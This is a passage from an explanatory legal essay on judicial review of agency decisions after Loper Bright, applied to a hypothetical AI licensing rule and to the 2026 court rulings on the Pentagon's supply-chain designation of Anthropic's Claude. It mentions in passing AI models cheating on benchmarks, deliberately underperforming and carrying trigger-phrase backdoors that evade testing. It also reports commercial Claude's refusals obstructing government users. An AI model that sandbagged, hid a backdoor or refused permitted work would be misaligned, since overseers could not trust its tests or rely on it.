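| Who chooses the comparison? | The agency, if its reading is reasonable | The court | The Secretary, within limits set by the court |
| What is the agency's view worth? | It binds the court | As much as its reasoning persuades | It stands if the Secretary gives good reasons |
| Can a new Secretary switch readings? | Yes | Not after a court has ruled | Yes, with an explanation |
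| What happens to the 60-point rule? | It probably survives | It falls if the court prefers the developer's reading | It probably survives |

Five words in the statute thus restore much of what the agency lost, but the exact wording matters. A developer might argue that "determined" lets the Secretary apply the phrase to particular models but leaves its meaning to the courts. The nuclear law avoids this problem by referring to hazards "as defined by regulations". The statute could give the Secretary both powers, first to define the phrase by regulation and then to determine which models fit it.

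Congress would also have to choose who gets any powers it delegates. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told FedScoop that the ruling strengthens the case for an agency devoted to AI, because no single agency is yet responsible for regulating it.

Congress would take a greater legal risk if it required courts to accept every reasonable reading the agency gives of an AI law, which would amount to *Chevron* for one statute. Bamberger and colleagues think *Loper Bright* implies that Congress cannot take legal interpretation away from the courts, and Justice Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* had violated the Constitution. Giving the agency discretion over one named term is much safer legally, since the majority explicitly approved it.

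But the grant protects a Secretary who raises the score from 60 to 90 as well as one who lowers it to 40, so a hospital that feared lax rules might prefer a court's fixed reading. Goodman similarly argued that many critics of the ruling imagined conservative judges striking down a pro-regulation president's rules, but that the positions can reverse.

### How often do agencies win?

Agencies won far more often in the federal appeals courts when judges applied *Chevron* than when they did not. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), the largest study of the doctrine in those courts, examined 1,558 agency interpretations in published decisions from 2003 to 2013 that referred to *Chevron*. Judges upheld 71 per cent of the interpretations overall, 77.4 per cent when they applied *Chevron* and 53.6 per cent when they did not. The rate was 56 per cent under *Skidmore* and 38.5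 per cent when judges interpreted the statute from scratch.

Agencies owed most of their success under Chevron to its second step. Courts that found a clear answer from Congress at the first step sided with the agency only 39 per cent of the time, while those that went on to the second step upheld 93.8 per cent of agency readings. Across all standards of review, agencies won 82.3 per cent of cases about long-standing readings but 65.9 per cent of those about new ones. An AI regulator would have to defend new readings.

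The gap of nearly 25 points should not all be credited to *Chevron*, because judges decided whether to apply it, and a judge who found an agency's reading unconvincing had a reason to look for an exception. The pattern was also much weaker in the Supreme Court. An earlier study by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer, covering 1984 to 2006, found that agencies there won 76.2 per cent of cases under *Chevron*, 73.5 per cent under *Skidmore* and 66 per cent with no deference.

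*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. It was written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports regulation. Agencies' readings prevailed in 52 of the cases, or 57 per cent, which Goodwin and Holm compare with more than 70 per cent under *Chevron*. They mention Barnett and Walker's 77.4 per cent, but that figure covers only cases in which a court applied *Chevron*. The fairer comparison is with the 71 per cent for all interpretations in that study, which makes the fall about 14 points. With so few cases, chance alone could move the 57 per cent by about 10 points either way.

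The breakdown by how courts read the statute is more useful to anyone drafting an AI law. When courts concluded that Congress had given the agency discretion, agencies won 16 of 18 cases. When courts found the statute unambiguous, agencies won only four of 19. In the remaining cases that courts decided by looking for the best reading, agencies won 27 of 49. Skidmore made no visible difference there, since agencies won eight of the 15 cases in which judges used it.

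The agencies' 16 wins out of 18 support the advice to write discretion into the statute, but they do not prove that the wording caused the wins. Once a judge has decided that Congress left a matter to the agency, the hardest part of the agency's case is over. The same was true at *Chevron*'s second step, where agencies almost always won. Goodwin and Holm also found several terms that courts might have treated as granting discretion but did not.

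The Americans for Prosperity Foundation accepts that agencies now win less often and welcomes the change. Its reply argues that *Chevron* encouraged agencies to stretch their powers, so the lower win rate shows that courts are correcting them. It denies that express grants of discretion are *Chevron* under another name, because judges must now determine the limits of each grant themselves. It concedes that a determined judge could find such grants too readily. Ryan Mulvey, who wrote the reply, helped represent the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, so both sides of this exchange had a stake in the result.

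An earlier review, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025), suggests that the type of agency decision matters. It covers the first six months after the ruling, including every federal appeals decision that cited the case and the district court decisions that discussed it seriously. Courts blocked new rules or sent them back to the agency in 31 of 37 decisions on direct challenges (83.8 per cent). But they upheld agency orders, which include permits and penalties for individual companies, 71 per cent of the time. Excluding criminal cases and prisoners' petitions, the government won 62.8 per cent of the time overall.

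The 31 decisions represent fewer than 31 defeated rules, because several courts ruled on the same rule and some only suspended a rule while the case continued. Craig also thinks many of the rules would have been in trouble anyway. He suggests that orders do better than rules because they mostly apply a statute in familiar ways, while rules are more likely to apply it in new ones. An AI agency that judged models one at a time instead of setting a general threshold might therefore not get the same advantage, since its first refusal to license a frontier model would be a new use of the statute whether it came through an order or a rule.

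### Why win rates mislead

*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) covers the longest period. Stiglitz used language models to search about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, going back to 1875, and found about 28,000 cases in which an agency had interpreted a statute. Law students read hundreds of decisions and recorded whether the court had accepted the agency's view, and Stiglitz used their answers to train a model to label the rest. The labels scored 0.84 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, so some are wrong.

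He compared the years before 1937, when courts were supposed to decide legal questions for themselves, with a transitional period up to 1984 and then with the *Chevron* era. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the law became more deferential. Some of his comparisons followed the same judges before and after a change in the law, so new appointments would not distort the result. He did not measure how often agencies have won since *Loper Bright*.

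His finding appears to contradict Barnett and Walker's, but both could be right if judges, agencies and challengers all adjust to the law. Barnett and Walker compared cases in which judges chose different standards during the same years, whereas he examined whether agencies' overall record changed when the official standard did.

Stiglitz uses a simple model to show how agencies might adjust. In it, an agency's reading of a statute can range from 0 (very cautious) to 1 (very bold). Each judge accepts readings up to a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an agency that chooses boldness x wins with probability 1 − x. It gains x if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its expected gain is x(1 − x). This is greatest at x = 0.5, where the agency wins half its cases.

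If deference raised every judge's limit by 0.2 and the agency changed nothing, it would win 70 per cent of its cases. But its expected gain is now x(1.2 − x), which is greatest at x = 0.6, so it writes a bolder rule and wins 60 per cent. The win rate rises by only 10 points, even though deference is much stronger, because the agency uses half of its advantage to ask for more.

If a court then ends deference without warning, judges apply their ordinary limits to the bold rules the agency has already written, and the agency wins only 40 per cent of cases. Its win rate recovers to 50 per cent once it returns to writing more cautious rules.

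| Stage | Boldness of the rule | Agency's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deference | 0.5 | 50% |
| Deference begins and the agency has not adjusted | 0.5 | 70% |
| Deference continues and the agency has adjusted | 0.6 | 60% |
| Deference ends while courts review the old rules | 0.6 | 40% |
| The agency adjusts again | 0.5 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they give a reason for caution about the early studies of *Loper Bright*. Many of the rules that courts reviewed in those months date from the *Chevron* era, so the first win rates may exaggerate the lasting change. The model also fits the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's claim that *Chevron* made agencies bolder, but it cannot show that the bolder rules went too far, because Congress might have wanted a regulator to read its powers broadly.

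Challengers also change which cases they bring. When courts defer, a company may not challenge a rule that it expects to survive, so the safest rules never reach a judge and the agency's record in court looks worse than it should. After a ruling like *Loper Bright*, people with weak claims may be more willing to bring them. Many of the cases in Craig's study came from prisoners who cited the decision in disputes over early release, and judges often dismissed their arguments quickly. Such cases raise the government's win rate but are almost no evidence of how a court would treat a limit on an AI model's cyberattack skill.

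Stiglitz also offers two reasons why the official standard might matter less than lawyers think. Courts are too busy to review most agency cases in full, so they tend to defer whatever the doctrine is. In the few cases that judges care strongly about, they can usually reach the result they want. Under *Chevron*, for example, a judge could avoid deferring by declaring the statute clear at the first step. Judges would almost certainly care strongly about a dispute over a frontier model, so an AI agency could expect less of the routine deference that other agencies receive in their everyday work.

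Win rates leave out the rules that agencies decide not to issue. Cary Coglianese, a specialist in administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, told FedScoop that he expected the ruling's real effects to come from agencies' own lawyers advising more caution. In the benchmark example, the agency's lawyers might recommend a threshold of 80 instead of 60, so that the developer's model, which scored 64, would need no licence. The developer would then have no reason to sue, and the change would not appear in any win rate.

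## How closely do courts check an agency's scientific judgement?

Suppose a court has upheld a rule that a model needs a licence if it solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the agency refuses a licence to a model that solved 64. The developer can still argue that the agency ran a bad test or drew the wrong conclusion from the result. *Loper Bright* was about how judges read statutes, and courts still review an agency's evidence and reasoning under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which is much more deferential to the agency.

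Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that judges must first settle the legal questions without deferring to the agency, and only then review its reasoning leniently. A judge who begins by asking whether the agency was reasonable may end up deferring on the law as well. In the licensing case, the judge decides what "increase the risk" means, but mostly accepts the agency's view of whether the hacking tasks resemble real attacks.

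### Four ways to lose

The modern test comes from a dispute about car safety. In 1977 the federal road safety agency required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned automatic belts for about 99 per cent of cars, and owners could permanently detach most of these belts. The agency scrapped the rule because it would cost about $1 billion and the agency could no longer predict much benefit from it, and insurers sued.

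In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that judges may not substitute their judgement for the agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. He listed four errors that would normally make a rule arbitrary, and each could occur in the cyberattack case.

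| Error | How an AI agency might make it |
|---|---|
| It relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider | It refuses the licence partly because the developer criticised the government |
| It entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem | It ignores the developer's evidence that the model had seen the answers in training |
| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence | Its own logs show that the model cheated on 8 of the 64 tasks, which leaves only 56 |
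| Its decision is too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference in view | It calls a model that failed every task more dangerous than one that passed them all |

The road safety agency lost mainly on the second ground. It still believed that airbags worked, but it had never considered requiring them in every car, and all nine justices thought it had to explain why. White added that an agency need not discuss every alternative anyone can imagine, but this one had to discuss airbags because the existing rule already included them. Similarly, if an AI agency's own rules allowed a limited release to vetted security teams, the agency would take a risk by refusing all release without discussing that option.

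In court, defenders of the decision raised problems with airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The justices would not consider these reasons because the agency had not given them when it made the decision. Similarly, an AI agency that had written only "64 out of 100, licence refused" could not later defend the refusal with a good expert report.

The justices split five to four over the seatbelts, where the evidence was uncertain. In surveys, drivers whose cars had automatic belts used them more than twice as often as other drivers used ordinary belts. The agency thought the surveys proved little, because the cars with automatic belts would not start unless the belt was fastened, and their buyers were unusual. White accepted that this was a question for the agency's experts, but he faulted the agency for overlooking inertia. Someone who reattached an automatic belt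 once would be protected on every later trip without doing anything, so occasional users might well become regular ones. He wrote that agencies may act on uncertain evidence but cannot justify a decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". The four dissenters thought the agency had explained itself well enough, and that a new administration could weigh costs and benefits differently.

A judge reviewing the licence refusal should therefore not rerun the test, choose a better benchmark, or decide whether success on practice networks would carry over to a real hospital. But the judge should be able to follow the agency's reasoning on these points from its record. The record would need to show which version of the model the testers used, what tools and how many attempts it had, how they scored it and dealt with suspected cheating, and how the agency answered the developer's objections.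 It should also discuss the margin of error, which is about 54 to 73 per cent for a score of 64 out of 100. The agency could reasonably decide to block a model in that range, but it should say that it is doing so out of caution.

A developer that won in court might wait a long time for the agency's new decision. After *State Farm*, the government adopted a new rule that phased in airbags or automatic belts from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. The phase-in started nearly five years after the agency had scrapped the old rule.

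### Should judges study the science?

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, argued about how much science they needed to understand. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Nobody could isolate the harm from car exhaust, because people also took in lead from food and old paint. Manufacturers demanded proof of actual harm. A panel of three judges struck the rule down, but the full court upheld it five to four.

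Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, said the EPA could rely on many "inconclusive but suggestive" studies that pointed the same way, without a single decisive one. He examined the studies in detail. In one, volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 18 weeks, and the average lead in their blood rose from about 20 micrograms per 100 grams to 37. The manufacturers objected that this was still below the EPA's warning level of 40. Wright answered that the EPA was worried about a lifetime of exposure, and that the manufacturers were in effect complaining that the experiment had ended before anyone was poisoned.

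The dissenters studied the same record of more than 10,000 pages and found the evidence far too thin. Judge Malcolm Wilkey quoted the head of the White House science office, who saw no correlation between lead in the air and lead in the blood at the levels found in American communities.

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to uphold the rule but thought the case showed why judges should stay out of scientific disputes. He called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He expected judges with opposing views to find plausible but simplistic reasons to prefer different studies. He wanted courts to concentrate on the agency's procedures, so that scientists and the public could see the evidence and expose mistakes before the agency decided.

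Judge Harold Leventhal, who also voted to uphold the rule, favored restraint but thought this amounted to "abdication." He argued that Congress could safely delegate broad powers to agencies only because courts checked how agencies used them. Judges already learned enough about technology to decide patent cases, he said, and reviewing an agency was easier because they did not have to find the right answer themselves. They needed only enough background to tell whether the agency had acted rationally.

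Leventhal seems right about much of the evidence in an AI case. A judge can quickly learn why ten attempts at a break-in produce more successes than one. Bazelon is more convincing on harder questions, such as whether a model deliberately underperformed, because researchers who work on the problem are more likely than a judge to notice a flaw. But good procedure doesn't help if an agency ignores what it heard at the hearing, so someone still has to compare the evidence with the decision, as the Supreme Court did in *State Farm*.

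### Two rulings on nuclear waste

Bazelon's approach had already suffered a serious defeat. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear waste when licensing power plants. It had published its staff's study, taken written comments from more than 40 people and organisations, and held a two-day hearing, but had not let opponents cross-examine its experts. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Bazelon, held that these procedures were not enough.

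The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice Rehnquist (1978) explained that courts may not normally demand more procedure than Congress has required. If judges could decide afterwards that a hearing should have been more thorough, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial every time. Congress or the agency itself would therefore have to adopt Weinberg's proposal for adversary hearings on questions that science cannot settle.

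Rehnquist acknowledged that the Constitution may require additional procedures when an agency's decision singles out a very small number of people on individual grounds. A refusal to license one company's model fits that description much better than a general rule does, so the developer might have a right to see and answer the evidence against it. A hospital worried about the model would have a weaker claim to such procedures.

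The nuclear dispute returned to the Supreme Court five years later, this time over the substance of the rule. The commission's successor had assumed that buried waste would never leak, but admitted that it could not be certain. The court of appeals found the assumption arbitrary, but all eight participating justices disagreed. Justice O'Connor wrote in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

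Government lawyers would probably quote that sentence in any case about frontier AI. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) likewise describes deference as arguably at its peak on scientific and highly technical matters. But O'Connor also relied on the fact that the assumption had a limited purpose and was a single entry in a table that elsewhere exaggerated the dangers, for example by assuming that all the gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. She relied too on the agency's disclosure of how it might be wrong, including the possibility that a geological fault or a meteor strike would let water in.

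An AI agency's prediction that attackers will get past a model's safeguards within two years is surely at the frontiers of science. The agency's case would be stronger if it listed the prediction's weaknesses, as the nuclear regulator had done, but weaker if the refusal depended entirely on that prediction, with no cautious estimates elsewhere to balance it. The Supreme Court decided *State Farm* only 18 days after *Baltimore Gas*, so the justices evidently did not think a technical subject excused an agency from explaining itself.

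### A smog plan and a railway

In more recent cases, much has depended on one missing explanation. In 2023 the EPA adopted a plan to reduce smog drifting from 23 states into others. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the EPA had chosen the most cost-effective pollution controls on the assumption that every state would take part, but said the plan would apply unchanged if some dropped out. Courts then exempted many of the states in separate cases.

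The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four on 27 June 2024, the day before *Loper Bright*. Justice Gorsuch accepted that there might be a reason why the number of states made no difference, but wrote that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan*, 2024). The environmental law blog Legal Planet notes the EPA's reply that it had already closed the record when the states dropped out. In a dissent quoted by the trade magazine The Driller, Justice Barrett complained that the majority had acted in a highly technical case without fully engaging with the "voluminous record". She also thought nobody had raised the problem specifically enough in comments.

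An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it sets its threshold at 60 tasks because no downloadable model solves more than 40, and a commenter warns that one soon will. If the agency ignores the warning and a downloadable model then solves 62, a court might suspend the rule even though nobody has found a flaw in the benchmark.

The Supreme Court was much more lenient in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. Federal officials had written an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that it needed more analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The justices reversed that decision without dissent and told courts to defer substantially to agencies' choices about how much such studies should cover.

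The two rulings are compatible if the EPA's fault was failing to address a problem, because the railway officials had considered the wider effects and explained where their analysis stopped. A more cynical reading is that the Court sided with industry both times. *State Farm* is a counterexample, since the Court there ruled against an agency that was deregulating. On either reading, an AI agency is safest if it answers every serious objection in writing before it decides.

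### The science charade

In 1995 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the term "science charade" for agencies' habit of presenting value choices as scientific findings. For example, officials might choose a threshold of 60 tasks because they would rather hold back a safe model than release a dangerous one, but announce that testing "shows" 60 to be the danger level. Judges are less likely to overturn a scientific finding, and the public may not realise that officials made a value choice. Courts that defer most on scientific questions therefore give agencies a reason to exaggerate how much of a decision is scientific.

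But agencies can win in court without passing off policy choices as science. In *Ethyl*, the EPA openly said that a blood lead level of 40 was not a sharp line between health and disease, and that it was "prudent" to treat higher levels as a warning. The court upheld that choice because the statute allowed caution. Congress could encourage similar candour about AI by requiring the agency to publish its measurements separately from its judgement about how much risk to accept. Officials might still prefer to present their choices as science, since that lets them blame the science for an unpopular decision.

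Emily Hammond Meazell, another legal scholar, argued against extreme deference to science in 2011, saying that a court that defers as soon as it sees technical material gives up its chance to make the agency explain itself. She wanted judges to work through the science and explain it in plain language in their opinions, so that Congress and the public could follow the decision. Bazelon's objection applies here, because a judge who misunderstands the evidence will explain it badly, but a judge who tries may still discover that the agency's explanation makes no sense.

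Strict review can also slow agencies down. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The EPA took three years to change one number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. Agencies write at such length partly because any objection they leave unanswered may become the basis of a lawsuit. Bolinder would reduce this pressure by having courts uphold any decision that has a reasonable explanation, even if the decision seems unwise.

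Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, thinks strict review is worth the trouble. New presidents increasingly try to reverse their predecessors' policies completely, and the duty to support each reversal with reasons and evidence limits how far policy can swing. The same duty would slow an AI agency trying to tighten a lax threshold after a new model surprised everyone. Whether strict review is a good trade depends on whether the next change is more likely to be an overdue correction or a political reversal.

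Pierce also warns that the Supreme Court could overrule *State Farm*. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions but doesn't define those words. In a 1935 case, the justices upheld an agency's action because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification, without requiring any findings or evidence. The Court has shown little sign of returning to that approach, and in 2025 it unanimously applied agencies' duty to explain a change of position.

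The Act does not cover the president, because the president is not an agency. If Congress let the president personally decide which AI models were too dangerous to release, a developer might be unable to bring a *State Farm* challenge. If it wanted written reasons, Congress could give the power to an agency head or require the reasons in the statute.

### Secret tests and stale findings

AI makes this kind of review harder because the agency may want to keep its tests secret. Since 1973 the D.C. Circuit has required agencies to disclose the technical data behind a proposed rule in time for the public to comment. In 2008 it ordered the Federal Communications Commission to release parts of staff studies that the commission had blacked out. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, agreed because precedent bound him, but wrote that the disclosure requirement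 "cannot be squared with the text" of the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency that based a threshold on an unpublished benchmark might therefore lose in the D.C. Circuit today but win if a majority of the Supreme Court adopted his view.

Classified benchmarks are a harder problem. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but secrecy prevents the public scrutiny that Bazelon relied on. The judge may then be the only outsider checking the agency's work, which is the job Bazelon thought judges did worst. The agency could reduce the problem by publishing old tasks after replacing them, and by letting experts with security clearances examine the current ones on the developer's behalf.

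The agency's evidence may also include developers' confidential information. Suppose the agency finds a model unusually dangerous by comparing it with a competitor's unreleased model. The developer needs the competitor's results to challenge the comparison, but the competitor will want to keep them confidential. A court can let lawyers and outside experts see the results on condition that they do not share them with their clients. This works reasonably well for a company that can afford specialists, but much less well for a hospital that wants to challenge a licence.

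Findings can also go out of date before a court rules. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled about 20 months after the agency's decision, and the EPA waited more than two years for its final victory in *Ethyl*. A developer might have replaced the disputed model several times by then. Courts usually judge a decision on what the agency could have known at the time. In *Vermont Yankee*, the justices refused to fault officials for neglecting energy conservation before the oil shortages of 1973 had made it a serious topic. If an agency refused a licence because of a sound test, a court could therefore uphold the refusal a year later, even if a better test had since shown the model to be harmless.

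Congress could keep an agency's evidence more current by letting a finding expire after six months unless the agency repeated the test, or by giving developers a right to demand a new test. But each new test would lead to another decision that the developer, or a worried hospital, could challenge in court.

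## What did two courts make of the Pentagon's claims about an AI model?

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's claims about what Anthropic's frontier model, Claude, might do, and within a month they reached opposite results. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of sensitive military systems.

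Until then the Pentagon had seemed happy with Claude. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that all AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

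On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to yield. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude, on the grounds that the military could not do without the model. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on social media. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

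### Four pages about Claude

The technical case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He made three claims about the technology:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.
- Claude could "drift", meaning that it might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.
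- Because nobody can fully inspect how such a model works, the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael's explanation of why the risk had become unacceptable was mostly about the company's conduct. He cited its contract terms, its hostility in the press, and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked those questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

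The worry behind the memorandum was reasonable. An army that plans its operations around a model cannot easily replace it during a war, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. Developers deliberately train values into their models, and Anthropic accepts that models sometimes behave in ways their trainers did not intend. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company is free to turn down the government's business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

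### A model out of its maker's reach

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, set the designation aside. Two Anthropic executives had said that the military version of Claude is static once installed. Anthropic, they said, cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it, and the model cannot degrade on its own. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

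This evidence came from the company with the most to gain, but the government offered nothing to contradict it. Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when nobody genuinely disputes the important facts, so she did not have to choose between rival AI experts.

The government changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration that discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that live access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a new version before delivering it.

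Lin was not persuaded by the new argument either. The Pentagon tests each new model on the kind of work it is meant to do, then decides whether to install it. Many software suppliers could try to slip something into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in that officials did not trust it.

Lin's reliance on testing is the weakest part of her technical reasoning. A test shows only how a model behaves in the situations testers thought to try, so a model trained to misbehave in response to one rare phrase could pass thousands of tests. A government engineer could have explained this in a page or two, but the government gave Lin no evidence that its own tests would miss sabotage. A judge can hardly be blamed for not supplying that evidence herself.

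### Evidence from outside the record

Judges normally keep to the administrative record, but here it contained nothing about how Claude reaches military systems or who tests it. Lin therefore admitted a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, as background on the technology. She said she was not using it to decide whether the Pentagon had been right. The government could not easily object, because it had relied on the same declaration and had submitted two by Michael, both written after the decision. Anthropic could not have given its evidence to the Pentagon earlier, because it learned the basis for the designation only after it sued.

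Background is hard to separate from proof here, because once a judge knows that the company cannot reach an installed model, Michael's main claim looks wrong. Lin wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without the declaration. The exception still seems sensible for AI, because otherwise an agency could protect a technical mistake by leaving the technology out of its record.

She also admitted an email as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a deal.

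### "Even according maximum deference"

Section 3252, the law Lin applied, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise "subvert" it. She read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

Government lawyers argued that the court's review should be at its "most deferential" because predicting supply chain risks was within the Pentagon's special expertise. This echoes what the Supreme Court said about nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas*. Judge Lin answered that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because officials had given no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would turn to sabotage. A judge can defer to an agency's conclusion from weak evidence, but Lin found no evidence of planned sabotage, only a contract dispute and some criticism.

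She also held that the designation was arbitrary under the *State Farm* test and that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. On the constitutional claims, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond.

### Trapped in amber

The Pentagon had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

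On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade group, explains that Katsas took "manipulate" to mean only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" to mean to decline to allow it. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but thought they made no difference.

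On this reading, the government had little left to prove about the technology. Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, such as one against helping to make biological weapons, and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of values. Katsas noted that such restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once. He added that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

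Anthropic replied that it had no back door or "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a strong point, because a military that refused new versions would soon be using an outdated model. The Pentagon's power to reject an update therefore protects it less than Lin's ruling implies. But this limitation applies to every developer's models, including those of whichever company replaces Anthropic.

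Katsas's use of past refusals is less convincing. The incident Lin describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. Lin found that the disputed limits on the military version existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. A commercial model's refusals at a health agency are weak evidence of how the military version would behave in a war. They do show that what Anthropic builds into a model can obstruct a government user, which may have been enough under Katsas's broad reading.

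### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson had already called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her dissent was about the meaning of the statute, which lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore took "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. On that reading, a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms is not a supply chain risk, regardless of how its next model behaves.

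She also worried that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That matters for AI safety as well as for business, because if a developer's tests show that its model is too unreliable to control weapons, as Anthropic believed, the developer needs to be able to say so without being treated as an enemy.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not agreed by 20 November, but Morse predicted that day that it would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three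 is a small number on which to base a forecast. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's ruling blocks the other designation and the wider bans.

### Why did the courts disagree?

| | Section 3252 (Judge Lin) | 2018 law (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What is the broadest verb? | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Must officials find that milder measures are not reasonably available? | Yes | Yes |
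| Does the statute require notice to the supplier first? | No | Yes, unless the need is urgent |
| Who won? | Anthropic | The government |

The courts split mostly because the two laws are worded differently. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The wording also determined which technical facts mattered. Anthropic's inability to reach an installed model and the Pentagon's testing of each new one matter a great deal if the risk is secret sabotage. But if the risk is that a supplier controls what its product will refuse to do, Anthropic's own description of how it trains Claude is nearly enough to decide the case.

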